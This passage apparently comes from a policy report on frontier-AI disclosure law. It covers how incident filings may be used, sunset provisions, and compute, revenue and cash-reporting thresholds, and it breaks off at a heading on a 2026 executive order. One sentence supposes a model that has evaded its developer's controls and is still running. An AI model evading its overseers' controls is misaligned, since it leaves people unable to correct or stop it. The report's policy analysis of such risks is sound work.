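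A frontier developer could easily end up in the same position. It might write one account of an incident and send it to California, New York, a federal agency and the European Union. If Congress barred only the federal agency from using its copy, a state attorney general could build a case on another copy. The FRONTIER Act would make this easier by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports.

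A better restriction would apply to every government that receives the information. The 2022 cyber law does this in part, but the word "solely" means a regulator with its own reporting duty can use what it collects. The law is clearer than the patient-safety Act about private lawsuits. It bars the use of the report, and any material a company creates solely to prepare it, as evidence, but leaves the company's other records open to plaintiffs.

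### Business secrets after *Argus Leader*

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier to keep commercial information secret. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the federal food-stamp programme. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, but since 1974 most courts had required proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

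The Court rejected that test by a 6–3 vote. Information now counts as confidential at least when a business customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the business that it will stay private. The justices did not decide whether the assurance is required. Under a 2016 amendment, agencies may withhold a record only if they foresee harm from releasing it, and judges have disagreed about what this requires for business information.

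An AI developer that submits unpublished test results in confidence would therefore have a good claim to secrecy under federal law, even without a special exemption from Congress. An express exemption would mainly add certainty. The ruling does not protect anything the developer has already published, and state public-records laws have their own tests.

The ruling also does not limit what officials do with the information. The food-stamp statute lets the Agriculture Department rely on suspicious sales figures when it expels a shop for fraud, so a shop owner can keep sales data from the newspaper and still lose access to the programme because of it.

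### Most AI exemptions restrict only publication

Like *Argus Leader*, the AI texts mostly protect information from public disclosure. The exemptions in SB 53, Anthropic's proposal and the July text of the FRONTIER Act keep some filings from the public, but none would make it harder for an official to act against a model based on its developer's own filing. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would let developers redact sensitive details from what they publish but require them to give the Under Secretary unredacted copies.

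Unlike the system that worked in aviation, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department both receive the filings and issue the emergency orders. Congress could instead require incident reports to go to a body with no power over releases. That body would pass on warnings about shared hazards and refer only serious cases to Commerce.

There is a good argument against going that far. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) want reports of harm to help governments apply and update their existing regulatory and enforcement powers. On this view, a government gains very little from learning of a dangerous model if it is not allowed to act on the knowledge. A model that has evaded its developer's controls may still be running when the government learns of it, whereas a pilot's slip is usually over by the time NASA reads about it.

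A strict ban could also be abused, as the airline's blank forms suggest. A developer might report every doubtful episode to make later enforcement harder, because the government would then have to prove that its evidence came from elsewhere. North's case shows how difficult that can be, even for prosecutors who knew about the problem in advance.

Congress could model a workable compromise on the aviation rule's exceptions. It could bar every federal and state agency from using a filing, or information derived from it, to delay or impose conditions on a release or to refuse a contract. Officials could still use a filing to seek an emergency order over a danger that meets a defined threshold, or to prosecute a crime or a deliberate false statement. As in the 2022 cyber law, a developer that failed to report on time would lose the protection.

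Even under this rule, officials would remember what they read in filings. An official who knows about a model's dangerous capabilities could call the developer about something else and still influence the launch. The rule would be easiest to enforce against formal acts, for which the government has to give reasons, and hardest against informal requests.

### Secrecy that hides informal licensing

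Secrecy makes such requests harder to detect. If only the developer and the agency have seen a filing, outsiders cannot tell whether a launch was delayed because of something in it. The cyber laws also exempt submissions from the rules on *ex parte* communications, which restrict private contact between officials and the parties to a decision. Congress did this so that companies could speak freely, but the exemption would also help an official who wanted to negotiate a release off the record. The administration has not published its 2026 framework for early access to models.

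Publishing every filing would be a poor remedy because some will describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Aggregate reports reveal less. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. These reports will help legislators follow the risks, but they cannot tell from a count of incidents whether officials have been delaying releases.

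A report designed to detect de facto licensing would also count official actions. It could give how often officials contacted developers about unreleased models, how many launches changed afterwards, and the typical time between a filing and a release. Because there are only five or six large developers, even these totals might identify a company, so the agency could publish them after a year's delay and send the details to congressional committees immediately. The 2002 infrastructure law is a precedent, since its disclosure limits do not keep protected information from Congress or GAO.

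The FRONTIER Act would require notice to the legislature of emergency orders, but this would miss any pressure that comes before an order. A duty to notify a legislative committee whenever an official asks a developer to delay or change a release would cover that earlier pressure. Officials would have an incentive to describe their requests as questions, so the duty should apply to any contact about the timing or terms of a release.

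Congress could also let developers waive confidentiality and publish their own filings and officials' responses, except for classified material. Many would stay quiet to preserve good relations with the agency, but officials could no longer count on their silence. A developer challenging the misuse of its filing could also show a court what it had disclosed and what the agency did next.

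## Legislative records: sunset provisions

Congress has twice allowed the 2015 cyber law that protects companies' threat reports to lapse, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It will lapse again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. A sunset provision is supposed to make legislators decide whether a law should continue. Since 1999 Congress has also let the independent counsel statute, a chemical-security programme and a foreign-surveillance power lapse, but only the independent counsel statute clearly ended because legislators had judged it a failure.

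### Who has to act

A sunset provision requires a law's supporters to find the votes to renew it before it expires, rather than requiring its opponents to find the votes to repeal it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, treats this as a change in the default rule. The change matters because passing any bill takes much time and bargaining, and because it strengthens the legislature against the executive. Elbridge Gerry argued similarly in the First Congress that without an end date, the President or a single chamber could block a law's repeal.

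The theory section's hypothetical example uses a scale from 0 (no review) to 10 (approval for every release). The House wants 2, the Senate 4 and the President 8. They agreed on 3, but the agency has pushed practice to 7, and the President can veto a bill that would restore 3. If the law expires after three years, practice returns to 0. The House prefers 0 to 7, so it can refuse to renew the agency's version. All three prefer 3 to 0, so a renewal that restores the original bargain can pass.

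The same deadline can help people who want to expand a law. Suppose the agency has stayed at 3, but an accident moves the House to 6. If the law is permanent, the Senate will accept amendments only up to 5, because beyond that it prefers to keep 3. If the law is about to expire, the Senate compares the new bill with 0 and will accept anything short of 8. Whoever writes the renewal bill can therefore ask for much more than they could get through an ordinary amendment.

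Gersen also thinks that sunsets can give legislators better information. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would make Congress debate the army again and give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen extends the argument to newly recognised risks, where a legislature's early guesses are likely to be poor, but doubts that sunsets always help, since legislators may pass a temporary law more easily and then review it less carefully at renewal. Kysar (2011) goes further and disputes that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

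### Three lapses

The independent counsel statute of 1978 let a panel of judges, at the Attorney General's request, appoint an outside prosecutor to investigate senior officials. Congress set it to expire after five years and changed it at each renewal. In 1983 Congress gave the Attorney General more discretion to decline a case, in 1987 it withdrew some of that discretion, and in 1994 it added spending controls. The 1994 renewal followed a lapse of about eighteen months, which came after Republican anger at the Iran-Contra investigation.

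By 1999 an independent counsel, Kenneth Starr, had spent years investigating President Clinton, and both parties had seen prosecutors with few limits pursue their own side. The Justice Department opposed another renewal, and Starr testified against it. Congress let the statute expire that June. Much as Hamilton would have wanted, legislators made the decision after watching the law operate for two decades and hearing evidence.

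Existing investigations continued, though, because the statute let independent counsels finish their work. The one investigating Henry Cisneros, a former housing secretary, did not publish a final report until January 2006. For new cases, the Justice Department wrote regulations that let the Attorney General appoint a special counsel, who has less independence.

The chemical-facility security programme, by contrast, lapsed in July 2023 although Congress had not decided to end it. Companies that held dangerous chemicals had to report them to the government, and the about 3,200 sites that officials judged high-risk needed an approved security plan and had to admit inspectors. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, and the chemical industry's main trade association wanted it to continue. Senator Rand Paul, who doubted the programme's value, objected to passing the bill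 without a recorded vote, and the Senate left for its summer recess.

Officials could still offer voluntary help, but they lost the power to require reports, enforce security plans, inspect sites or check workers' names against the terrorist watch list. CISA, which ran the programme, had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third of them found at least one security gap. At that rate, two years without inspections would mean about 3,800 missed visits and at least 1,280 cases in which security gaps went unreported to the government. These figures come from the agency that lost its power, and some of the gaps may have been minor. Two years after the lapse, Congress had still not restored the programme.

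The 2015 cyber law first lapsed when the government shut down on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026. After it lapsed again, Congress extended it to the end of September. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that it was then extended to 11 December.

Few legislators seem to want the cyber law to end. Roll Call attributed the delay in June partly to political objections to CISA, a separate matter from whether companies should be able to share threat data. By October, Senator Paul was insisting that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The deadline has given Paul leverage over a law that would otherwise have stayed in force.

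The gaps' effect on reporting is harder to establish. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) recounts warnings from industry groups and federal officials that companies would share less without legal protection. The prediction is plausible, but it came from people who wanted renewal. Sharing through the government's automated system had also collapsed years before the first lapse, so a low figure during a gap would be weak evidence that the lapse reduced sharing.

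Even if the law lapses, its protections continue to apply to information that a company shared before the end date. An AI law needs a similar clause, because otherwise a developer could file its safety tests in confidence and lose that confidentiality if Congress missed the deadline to renew the law.

### The surveillance power that Congress kept renewing

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Congress created Section 702 in 2008, after a 180-day predecessor had expired, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Each renewal set a new sunset, and Congress has generally made its amendments when renewing the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America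 Act* (2025) explains.

The 2024 renewal supports both theories of what deadlines do.

| Wider powers | Narrower powers |
|---|---|
| More kinds of company must help, including many with access to communications equipment | The government may no longer collect messages that merely mention a target |
| Agencies may collect intelligence on the international trade in drugs that cause overdoses | FBI staff need approval, with few exceptions, to search for Americans' messages, and senior approval for politicians and the media |

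Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the new definition covered a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, counters that the renewal made more than 50 reforms to protect civil liberties and improve the FBI's compliance. They are largely describing different parts of the same bargain, which gave supporters of surveillance a broader power and critics tighter rules on using the information collected.

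The searches that critics disliked became much rarer. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The renewal cannot explain the whole drop, since it partly wrote the FBI's existing approval procedures into law. Goitein adds that the FBI failed to track all its searches, so the true numbers may be much higher. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to reform before Congress voted, but the figures cannot prove it.

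The Patriot Act, an earlier surveillance law, is a clearer example of Congress narrowing a law at renewal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* points out that when Congress renewed the act in 2006, it added privacy protections in response to fears about some of the original provisions. Emergency laws may be especially well suited to sunsets, because legislators write them when they are most frightened and review them when they are calmer. If an AI law passed just before an accident, legislators would be more frightened when they reviewed it than when they wrote it.

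Congress broke its habit of renewing section 702 in 2026. It passed a 45-day extension in April, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden let it through in return for a promise that the leaders of the intelligence committee would ask the administration to declassify a court ruling on the programme. They sent the letter, but the administration had not published the ruling by early December. The deadline had given Wyden enough leverage to obtain the request, but not the ruling.

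On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension of FISA Section 702, and the power lapsed the next day. The immediate cause was President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Democrats refused to extend the power while Pulte was due to have access to it. Trump opposed any extension without an accompanying election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). EFF, a digital-rights group that has long criticised the programme, credited Pulte with a reprieve that was "probably temporary".

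That was mostly deadlock, although the dispute over Pulte concerned who could be trusted with the power. Pulte led the agencies only briefly, but the law was still lapsed in November. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Himes and Senator Mark Warner then wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress arrived. Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said that real reform had never felt so close. Both sides based their timing on who would be voting, which has little to do with how the programme was performing.

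Supporters have tried to put both section 702 and the cyber law into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. More than 25 civil-society groups wrote that adding section 702 during final negotiations, without adequate debate and a vote, would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". Their complaint points to a weakness in Hamilton's argument. A deadline forces Congress to act, but legislators may hardly discuss a renewal that fills only a few pages of an enormous bill they must pass.

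### What the states learned from scheduled reviews

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. These laws set dates on which agencies and licensing boards would close unless the legislature renewed them after a review.

In 1982, Common Cause, the advocacy group that had promoted sunset laws, surveyed their results. States had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, abolishing about one in five and modifying about one in three. The abolished agencies were mostly minor boards, so the one-in-five figure overstates how much regulation disappeared. A 1990 survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney found that a dozen of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws had since repealed or suspended them, largely because the reviews took a great deal of legislators' time and saved little money.

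Texas kept its sunset review system and gave it permanent staff. In more than 500 reviews since 1977, the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 others. It has changed far more agencies through renewal bills, so on this record a scheduled review is much more likely to change an agency than to abolish it.

Sunsets have seldom removed licences. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons looked for occupations that American states had stopped licensing and found only eight cases in forty years. Licence holders have a strong reason to defend licensing because it keeps out competitors, while the customers who pay more are unlikely to attend a hearing. If an AI law required approval for releases, established developers might defend the requirement at its first renewal. The auditors that the FRONTIER Act would license would have the same reason to defend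 their own licensing.

Colorado ended its licensing of funeral directors through a sunset in the early 1980s. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose, and the next year the state voted to license the profession again. Colorado had gone about forty years without licensing and then voted to restore it within months of a scandal, as the theory that accidents drive regulation would predict.

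### Statute, power or order

An end date can apply to a whole statute, to one power within it, or to a single order that an official has issued. The consequences differ because each case requires different people to make different decisions.

| What expires | Who can keep it alive | What they must decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute | Congress and the President | Whether to have the law at all | The independent counsel law |
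| A power | Congress and the President | Whether officials still need that power | Section 702, one part of a larger surveillance law |
| An order | The official or court responsible for it | Whether present facts still justify it | The yearly court approval of surveillance under section 702 |

Section 702 ended in June 2026, but the surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and companies' protection from lawsuits continue until the orders expire. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the power lapsed. Defense One (2026) reported some doubt over whether agencies could add new targets under the old approvals. If a company refused to cooperate, the government could ask the court to compel it. In 2008 the court ruled that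 it could still enforce directives issued under the expired 180-day law.

If the court's approval expired, the effect would be greater than when the statute expired. The agencies would then generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, so most of the programme could not continue in that form.

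An expiring order can be useful because someone must examine current facts before renewing it. When the surveillance court's yearly approval came up for renewal in 2016 and 2017, the government admitted that analysts had broken rules on searching for Americans' messages, and the court delayed its approval. In April 2017 the National Security Agency stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, which had been a main source of the problem, and the court then approved the rest. Congress restricted the practice the following January but did not ban it completely until 2024, seven years after the renewal process had ended it.

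Congressional deadlock could not have caused that result. If legislators fail to agree, a statute with a sunset provision expires whether or not anyone thinks it should. An order lapses only if the responsible official or court declines to renew it, and that refusal ordinarily reflects a judgment about the case.

But a new finding restrains officials very little if they make it themselves and nobody checks it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the President continues it. Presidents have continued the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day orders are an intermediate case, because the Secretary of Commerce would make each new finding but courts could review the final orders.

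Officials may also replace an expired power with another. When the main export-control statute expired in August 2001, President Bush declared a national emergency and used emergency economic powers to keep the controls in place. The controls rested on those powers for almost all of the next seventeen years. In 2018 Congress passed a new export-control law with no end date. In June 2026 two Republican committee chairs similarly urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the surveillance gap left by section 702. A sunset on an AI agency's powers would give developers little protection if the government could exercise the same powers under export law.

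### An end date for AI rules

Frontier AI seems to fit Gersen's case for temporary legislation unusually well. Legislators are writing rules for a new risk they understand poorly, and they are likely to know much more in three years.

Congress might not be ready to act when the law expires. If a federal disclosure law lapsed for six weeks, as the cyber law did in 2025, the government could lose the right to hear about any incident in that period. If it lapsed for two years, as the chemical programme did, several generations of models could pass without a required report. The end date is also not tied to the level of danger. A law signed in January 2027 with a three-year life would expire in January 2030, even if developers were then using their most capable systems to build the next ones. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also hold back a release until the duty lapsed.

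If federal disclosure duties expired, state laws would fill part of the gap, but only if federal law no longer overrode them. The June 2026 draft had the advantage of proposing a three-year limit on its override of state AI laws. Any future law that puts a sunset on federal disclosure duties should end the override on the same day, so that Congress's failure to renew the duties would not leave both federal and state governments uninformed.

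A sunset can also leave outdated rules in force, because legislators who expect to reopen a law at its next deadline have less reason to amend it sooner. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report, the last meaningful changes to section 702 before 2024 came in the renewal that Congress passed six years earlier. Short extensions make this worse because they usually carry the old text forward unchanged. Six years would be a very long time to keep a definition of a frontier model, or a list of required tests, written for systems no longer in use.

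Congress could avoid most of these problems by putting end dates on powers to restrict models and making the basic reporting duties permanent. If it then failed to renew those powers in time, officials could no longer block a release but would still learn about incidents. That might be dangerous in an emergency, but the loss would be visible, and the incident reports would give legislators a reason to restore the powers quickly.

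Permanent duties could still grow, as the merger form did. To limit that growth, Congress could make each reporting requirement an agency adds by rule expire after two years unless the agency readopts it through notice and comment. The agency would have to explain what it had learned from the extra information, and a developer could challenge a weak explanation in court. If the agency missed the deadline, the filing would shrink to what Congress originally required instead of disappearing.

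## Counts of who is covered: threshold updates

A reporting duty can also grow without additions to the form. If a law sets its coverage threshold as a fixed number, rising prices or cheaper computing can bring more people under the duty every year. Cash reporting by American banks has grown a great deal this way.

### Cash reports above $10,000

Banks, casinos and some other businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The Treasury chose that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts the inflation-adjusted threshold at about $72,880 for 2023. If the threshold had risen with inflation, businesses would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014.

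Filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. Inflation is probably not the only cause, because the government has extended the duty to more kinds of business over the decades, and software is now better than bank tellers at spotting smaller transactions that add up to more than $10,000.

Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search system to open about 5.4 percent of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. FinCEN's estimates imply that a report costs about $3.40 to file, but some banks and credit unions gave GAO figures from $10 to $81. At 20.9 million reports a year, the total cost could be from $71 million to $1.7 billion annually.

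The police nevertheless want to keep the threshold. GAO's survey suggests that 76 percent of the agencies with direct access to the reports think a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the federal tax agency, found that nearly 67 percent of their investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with cash reports on file. This is limited evidence that the reports are useful, because anyone who runs a cash business may have them on file. GAO's usage figures support the police's position better. In fiscal 2023, agencies opened about 3.4 percent of the stored reports worth more than $50,000 and 2.2 percent of the smaller ones, so they were only about a third less likely to open a smaller report. A $20,000 threshold would have removed 65 percent of that year's reports, including some that investigators would have used.

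The Treasury can change the reporting threshold without Congress, because the statute gives the Treasury secretary "broad discretion" over it, according to America's Credit Unions' *Updated CTR/SAR thresholds would be ‘targeted, commonsense regulatory reform’*. FinCEN considered an increase in 2004 and asked users of the reports about one in 2019, but did not change the threshold. Congress then ordered a review by January 2022. Almost three years after that deadline, FinCEN told GAO that it would address the threshold in its required reviews. A House bill would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it periodically for inflation, according to Rep. Loudermilk's office's *Rep. Loudermilk Reintroduces Legislation to Modernize Financial Reporting and Protect Consumer Privacy* (2025). Anthony (2026) still gave the threshold as $10,000 in testimony to the House in May.

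FinCEN has been quicker to lower thresholds. In March 2025 it ordered money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, a figure it later raised to $1,000. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that FinCEN had also proposed cutting a separate threshold for records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, but dropped the plan in November 2026. FinCEN can move its thresholds in either direction, but it has little reason to ask for fewer reports, because the police use them and bear none of the cost of filing them.

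### Mergers below the threshold

In 2000, Congress passed a law that raised the threshold for merger notices from about $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001, and later tied it to growth in national output. Reported transactions fell from 4,926 in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, partly because a merger boom ended. The threshold is now about $134 million, according to Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*. Because output grows faster than prices, the exemption covers larger deals in real terms over time.

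The change let the economist Thomas Wollmann measure, in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), what companies do when they no longer have to notify anyone. He compared deals between the old and new thresholds, which became exempt, with deals above $50 million, which companies still had to report, before and after 2001. A recession should affect both groups, so comparing them removes that shared effect. In an invented example, mergers between competitors fall from 100 to 70 a year among the large deals but rise from 100 to 120 among the newly exempt ones. Without the exemption, one would expect the exempt group to fall to 70 too, so the exemption accounts for about 50 extra mergers a year.

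Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Effectively all of the increase was a response to the reduced scrutiny. The legal test for which mergers are illegal had not changed, and officials could still sue over a small deal, but they seldom heard about one in time.

This is the best evidence that raising a threshold has a drawback. It also shows a weakness in GAO's usage figures for cash reports. A filing duty can work by discouraging conduct that people would otherwise have to report, and usage figures can't measure that effect because a deal that never happened produces no report for an official to open.

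Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objects that the study does not establish harm to competition. The objection is fair, since some small competitors merge to cut costs. Later research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) found that companies manipulate deals to stay below the threshold, and that rivals' share prices and product prices rise afterwards. Rivals' shares might rise because investors expect more takeovers, but higher product prices are harder to explain without some loss of competition.

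According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), the agencies investigated about 10 percent of all mergers reported in 2020, and the rate was only slightly lower, about 8.4 percent, for those less than $50 million above the threshold. Deals just below the threshold are probably similar, so officials are likely missing some they would have wanted to examine.

### Banks below $250 billion

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress applied stricter federal supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, which relieved about two dozen large banks of some or all of the extra requirements. The Federal Reserve could still impose stricter standards on banks with at least $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed many of those standards.

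Silicon Valley Bank had about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018 and $209 billion at the end of 2022. It failed in March 2023, and Signature Bank, with about $110 billion, failed two days later. Officials invoked a systemic-risk exception to protect all depositors at both banks. Both were well below the threshold meant to identify the banks most dangerous to the financial system.

In its own review, published that April, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser rules and the less assertive supervision that came with them. It estimated that under the earlier rules Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. Defenders of the 2018 law reply that supervisors already knew the bank was in trouble, since it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Customers also withdrew $42 billion in one day, far more than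 ordinary liquidity rules prepare a bank for. The higher threshold probably removed one useful warning, but supervisors' slowness to act on the warnings they had seems to have mattered at least as much.

The bank almost quadrupled in size in four years, and an AI developer can grow much faster. Yet the FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds only every two years, and that review could not lower them.

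### Counting models

AI laws mostly measure size by the computation used in training. The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 models from 12 developers, publicly announced up to mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Epoch put only two of them above 10^26, the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

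Forecasters expect the number of models above the higher threshold to rise steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. Another extrapolation has a median of 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148. The two forecasts roughly agree, since a constant growth rate between Epoch's figures for 2027 and 2030 would give about 118 models by the end of 2028.

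Epoch's forecasts are hard to check against what has happened. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, wrote in May that only a handful of models were believed to have passed 10^26, which would put the count below Epoch's median. But Sexton relied on Epoch's work from 2025, and newer models may be missing. Many developers no longer publish the figures needed to estimate computation. Epoch could not estimate it for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and listed 22 more models that might be above 10^25. When Epoch infers computation from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2. An agency would therefore depend heavily on developers' own calculations to know who was covered.

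The number of developers matters more than the number of models to a company asking whether it will have to file. Epoch's list has 33 models, almost three per developer. At that ratio, 235 models would come from about 85 developers, though the largest companies may well release more than the average.

The dollar thresholds will also cover more developers as spending grows. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) reports that spending on the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year. If its spending grew at that rate, a developer that has spent $100 million on AI over 36 months would reach the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold in about two years and eight months.

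### A fixed threshold over four years

Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach a fixed computing threshold. At the same time, better training methods let developers build capable models while staying below it.

According to Epoch's figures, training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year and spending 2.4-fold, so the computation a dollar buys has grown roughly 1.8-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

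In a hypothetical example, 10^26 operations cost $300 million today, five developers can afford them, and the number who can doubles each time the cost halves. The table uses the slowest estimate of how fast methods improve, a factor of 3 a year.

| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Developers who can pay it | Operations needed to match a year-0 frontier model | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
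| 0 | $300 million | 5 | 10^26 | $300 million |
| 2 | $93 million | 16 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $10 million |
| 4 | $29 million | 52 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $350,000 |

By year 4, ten times as many developers could cross the compute threshold, but any of them could match the original frontier model with about an eightieth of the computation that triggers the duty. Better training methods would make the compute threshold seven times looser, for a given capability, in less than two years, while inflation took 51 years to make the cash threshold about seven times stricter in real terms.

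*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four other ways developers can stay below the threshold, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers. The last could be especially effective. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the laws that *Beyond Training* compares attaches a duty to computation used after training. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

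Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which danger the law is meant to address. If the main worry is that the newest models will have abilities no earlier model had, the threshold should rise with the frontier, and year-4 copies of a year-0 model matter much less. If the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability becomes cheaper, unless defences have improved. AI laws are meant to address both dangers, and a single threshold can't be adjusted to suit both.

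### Who may move the threshold

| Who decides | What this protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature, on a department's advice (California) | Officials who want to widen the duty themselves | Changes that outpace the legislature |
| An agency, upward only (FRONTIER Act) | Wider coverage by rule, and fixed numbers that catch more developers each year | Dangerous models trained with less computation |
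| The European Commission, in either direction (EU AI Act) | A threshold that becomes too high or too low | Pressure on individual developers |
| Officials using classified tests (the June 2026 order) | Developers who train to just below a known number | Developers' need to know in advance whether they are covered |

California's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations by January 2027. The legislature can ignore them, as the Treasury has so far ignored calls to raise the cash threshold. If legislators disagree and leave the threshold unchanged, the duty would reach more developers as costs fall, while its coverage of any given capability would narrow as methods improve.

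The FRONTIER Act's threshold can only be raised, which guards against FinCEN's habit of lowering thresholds more readily than raising them. But the Under Secretary might not use the power to raise it. FinCEN has had such a power for half a century, and its habit has persisted. An automatic index would be more dependable, as it has been for merger notices. Congress could index the threshold to the largest known training run, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of its computation. In Epoch's median scenario, 11 such models are released in 2030, while 235 would by then have passed a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. But an agency would have to know the size of the largest run, which developers may keep secret, and one company's enormous model could remove its rivals' duties overnight.

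The EU's Act lets the Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Sexton favours this flexibility and notes that the California and New York laws have no equivalent. Such flexibility would cover an efficient but dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act's thresholds would miss.

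Designation also gives officials more leverage than changing a general threshold does. An official can tell one company that cooperation might make designation unnecessary, while a new threshold needs a published rule and applies to every developer. The Federal Reserve's treatment of banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank points to the opposite risk, that officials will not use such a power.

A wider duty also needs staff to read the disclosures. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Sexton cites a projection of 357 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2030, about ten for each of those people, though developers will have retired many of them by then. A staff shortage could leave developers unsure of their legal position, as the FTC's 2021 warning letters left merging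 companies.

Officials can update classified tests fastest, because they don't need a vote or a public rule. The tests can also measure what a model does, so a developer can't avoid coverage by training a model cheaply. But they do the most to encourage de facto licensing. A developer can check its training records against a published number on its own, whereas under the June 2026 order it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. It has to ask before release, when officials have the best opportunity to suggest a delay.

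Congress could fix the main flaw in the FRONTIER Act by setting different rules for updating each type of threshold. The revenue and spending thresholds protect small companies, so it makes sense to let the agency raise but not lower them. The agency could raise or lower the computing threshold through notice and comment, as long as any reduction applied only to developers that met the revenue and spending thresholds. A large company then could not avoid the disclosure duty by training the same model with less computation, and a start-up that trained an efficient model would remain exempt.

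This would leave dangerous models from small developers uncovered, and such models will become more common if the cost of matching today's frontier falls as quickly as in the example. Lowering the threshold for everyone would help only for a while. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI by computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover a great many people doing nothing dangerous.

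## Case report: the no-licensing clause in the June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a classified test of a model's capabilities to decide which models it covers, whereas most AI laws use a published numerical threshold. It also contains a construction clause against licensing. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. The department could do this without violating the clause, which is much narrower than many readers thought.

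### The order and its clause

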